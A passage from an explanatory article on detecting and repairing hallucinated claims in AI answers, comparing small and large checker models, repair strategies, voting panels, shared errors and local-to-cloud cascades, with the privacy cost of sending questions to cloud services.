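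MiniCheck-FT5 scored within a point of GPT-4 and cost 24 cents to run on about 13,000 claims, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* page says the company's 7B checker runs comfortably on consumer laptops. A 27B checker stored at 4 bits would nearly fill a 24 GB graphics card, so the checker and the model that writes the answers would have to be loaded one at a time.

These small models' scores come from special training. To create training examples, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, then build a document around them. They then left out one of the sentences to produce an almost identical document that no longer supported the fact. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1B Gemma model to write a short reason before each verdict, which raised its score from 55.7 to 78.1 per cent.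 Training it to give only the verdict raised the score to just 57.5 per cent.

Asking an ordinary local model whether a source supports a claim is therefore a poor substitute for a trained checker. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B without special training averaged 61 points across the 11 datasets, while GPT-4o averaged 84. (GPT-4o scores about 76 on the leaderboard's scale, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.)

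ThinknCheck's score probably overstates its accuracy, because Rao and colleagues trained it on examples from the same 11-part collection. On claims that required arithmetic, it was right 52.2 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Working out when a seven-year warranty ends takes arithmetic, so ThinknCheck might well miss a wrong date.

Two checkers with the same score can also make opposite mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts and give each a probability instead of writing text. On 2,675 answers based on documents, Perplexity's Decider and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7 per cent. The Decider missed 31.5 per cent of the answers that contained a hallucination and raised false alarms on 3.2 per cent of the rest. GPT-6 Sol missed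 only 5.9 per cent but raised false alarms on 28.8 per cent, and it cost about 120 times as much. Someone who can investigate every alarm would do better with GPT-6 Sol, but someone whose software deletes whatever the checker rejects might prefer the Decider.

### How many errors are left?

In an invented example, an answer contains 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A checker catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound claims. Deleting everything the checker rejects removes 16 unsupported claims and 8 sound ones. The shortened answer has 76 claims, 4 of them unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 20 to 5.3 per cent.

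That checker would have a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent, higher than any in the table above. The next table applies measured rates to the same 100 claims. The figures for the decision model and the frontier model come from Hobbs and Hinson, who tested each on its own, and the Qwen figures come from the repair study described below.

| Checker | Unsupported claims left | Sound claims lost | Unsupported share afterwards |
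|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| Commercial decision model | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.3% |
| Frontier model | 4.1 | 16.2 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B at 4 bits | 2.8 | 21.7 | 4.6% |

Each of them removes at least two thirds of the unsupported claims, but the strictest also removes more than a quarter of the sound claims.

The benefit depends on how many unsupported claims the answer contains. If only 5 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the invented checker would remove 4 of them along with 9 or 10 sound ones. Checking is therefore more useful for a small model that makes many errors. *VERITYGATE* (2026) reports that when models described structured data, checking and repair helped the smallest model a lot and Claude Sonnet only slightly. Even after repair, the share of claims that passed the checks was 26 percentage points lower for the smallest model than for Sonnet.

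### Deleting a claim or rewriting it

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways for a program to handle a rejected claim. The study used answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as suspect, and software split these into 7,926 claims. Qwen2.5 32B checked each claim against the source and rejected 3,014.

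The researchers then tried three repairs: deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having Qwen2.5 7B rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the software used a simpler repair or deleted the claim. For example, one answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the part about prison. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the rewrite kept the part about prison.

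Three models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, Qwen2.5 32B | Still faulty, Llama 3.1 70B | Still faulty, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

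Deletion gave the lowest hallucination rate according to all three judges, while rewriting kept the most content. These results partly follow from how the measures are defined, since a shorter answer has fewer places for an error. Nobody tested which version readers found more useful. In one case the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu, and the new sentence still counted as kept content.

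The size of the improvement is much less certain than the order. Of the 176 answers that people had marked as free of unsupported content, the Qwen judge accepted only 26 per cent and the Gemma judge 2 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B was also the checker, which may be why the improvement was largest when it was the judge.

The repairs also changed many apparently sound answers. Only 40 per cent of the checker's rejections matched passages that people had marked, and the software edited 83.5 per cent of the 176 clean answers. Deletion left those answers with about three quarters of their text. Flagging doubtful claims instead would keep all the text, but it relies on readers to check the source, and few do.

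Mulakkayala and colleagues also tested whether a larger detector is better at identifying suspect answers. They trained 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 five times each, and one run of each size failed to produce usable output. The remaining runs had average F1 scores of 74.8 for the 7B model and 78.8 for the 13B model. The difference is not statistically significant (confidence interval −5.5 to 13.4 points, p = 0.28). With so few runs, the experiment can't rule out that the larger detector is better, but it gives no firm reason to use the extra memory.

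### Combining several small models

In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models to locate false statements from memory, without a source. Each of the 1,000 main test sentences joined a true claim to a false one. One combined a false claim about visitor numbers at the Taj Mahal with a true one about who produced the film *Reds*. The researchers marked a claim as false when more than half of the models treated it as false.

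With the best prompt, which told the models to correct the sentence, the five-model vote judged 73 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the best single model, Ministral. The vote judged both claims correctly in 56 per cent of sentences, compared with 53 per cent for Ministral. Combining Ministral's answers to three different prompts did slightly better than the vote on single claims, at 75 per cent.

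The wording of the prompt mattered more than voting. With another prompt, Ministral caught 99 per cent of the false claims but also marked almost 90 per cent of the true ones as false. On 100 harder sentences that Kletz and colleagues wrote by hand, the best single model got both claims right only 48 per cent of the time.

Results are more encouraging when the models can read the source. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 method that combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It came within about 2.9 points of a frontier judge at 1/64 of the price. A home computer could run ten such models one after another, but slowly.

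Adding models can also make a panel worse. In *CoEval* (2026), a panel of two judges had a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and adding judges that agreed less with the others lowered it to 0.40. Weighting each judge by its agreement with the rest corrected for broken judges, but this failed once five judges with the same error outnumbered four good ones.

### Errors that a checker cannot catch

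A checker compares a claim with a text, so it approves a false claim whenever the text contains the same mistake. If the search supplies the leaflet for the previous boiler, the checker may confirm a five-year warranty with no sign that the right leaflet is missing. A true claim can also fail if the checker never receives the page that supports it. The checker tests only what the answer says, so it won't detect that an important condition, such as yearly servicing, was left out.

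A checker may also share errors with the model that wrote the answer, since a passage that misleads one model can mislead another. Using the same model for both jobs makes this more likely. Comparisons between checkers suggest that even very different models share many errors. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 claims to Jev, a cheap decision model, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both misjudged the same 66 claims, three times as many as would be expected if their errors were unrelated, though people may have labelled some of those claims wrongly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that cheap and expensive judges made errors in the same places.

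### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

When a local model's answer is doubtful, a program can pass the question to a larger cloud model instead of deleting the answer. This arrangement is called a cascade. To detect doubtful answers, the program can use the average probability that the local model gave to its first few tokens, as in *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026). It can also have the local model check its own answer, a method covered in the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

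*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example of what a perfect checker could achieve. Suppose a small model gets half the questions right, and the checker sends only the questions it got wrong to a second model. If the second model answers half of those correctly, the pair gets 75 per cent right overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). If it answers only a fifth of them correctly because the two models tend to make the same errors, the pair gets 60 per cent right.

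Savings have been smaller than the share of questions answered locally might suggest. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a local model turned questions into database queries and passed doubtful ones to Claude Opus 5.5. It handled 49 per cent of 348 questions. In one run, this cost 21 per cent less than using Opus alone, including rent for the local model's hardware, and accuracy didn't change significantly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a 7B mathematics model passed problems to the larger gpt-oss 20B when its internal activity suggested it would fail. Together, the two models matched the 91.2 per cent accuracy of gpt-oss 20B alone and cost 17 per cent less.

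Do Rosario and Atef tested a cascade in which a cheaper model, Jev, checked every claim and GPT-6 Astra rechecked those on which Jev was not confident. Both models are cloud services, so the cascade did not include a local model. It cut the price of checking 1,000 claims from $8.93 with Astra alone to $2.92, with about the same balanced accuracy. However, it approved 19.2 per cent of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1 per cent for Astra alone. Sending Astra a random selection of the same size worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was of little use in choosing which claims to recheck.

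Agreement between two cheap checkers may be a better sign that a claim is correct. When both of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7 per cent of the time. But both did so for only a fifth of the claims, and a frontier model had to check the rest.

These savings don't measure the loss of privacy. If a cascade passes half of someone's questions to the cloud, the cloud company receives those questions and any passages from private documents needed to answer them. In the boiler example, that would include an invoice with the owner's name and address. The program could ask permission before it sends anything. It could also pass doubtful questions to a larger model on the same computer, since the 7B and 20B models in the mathematics experiment are small enough to run at home.
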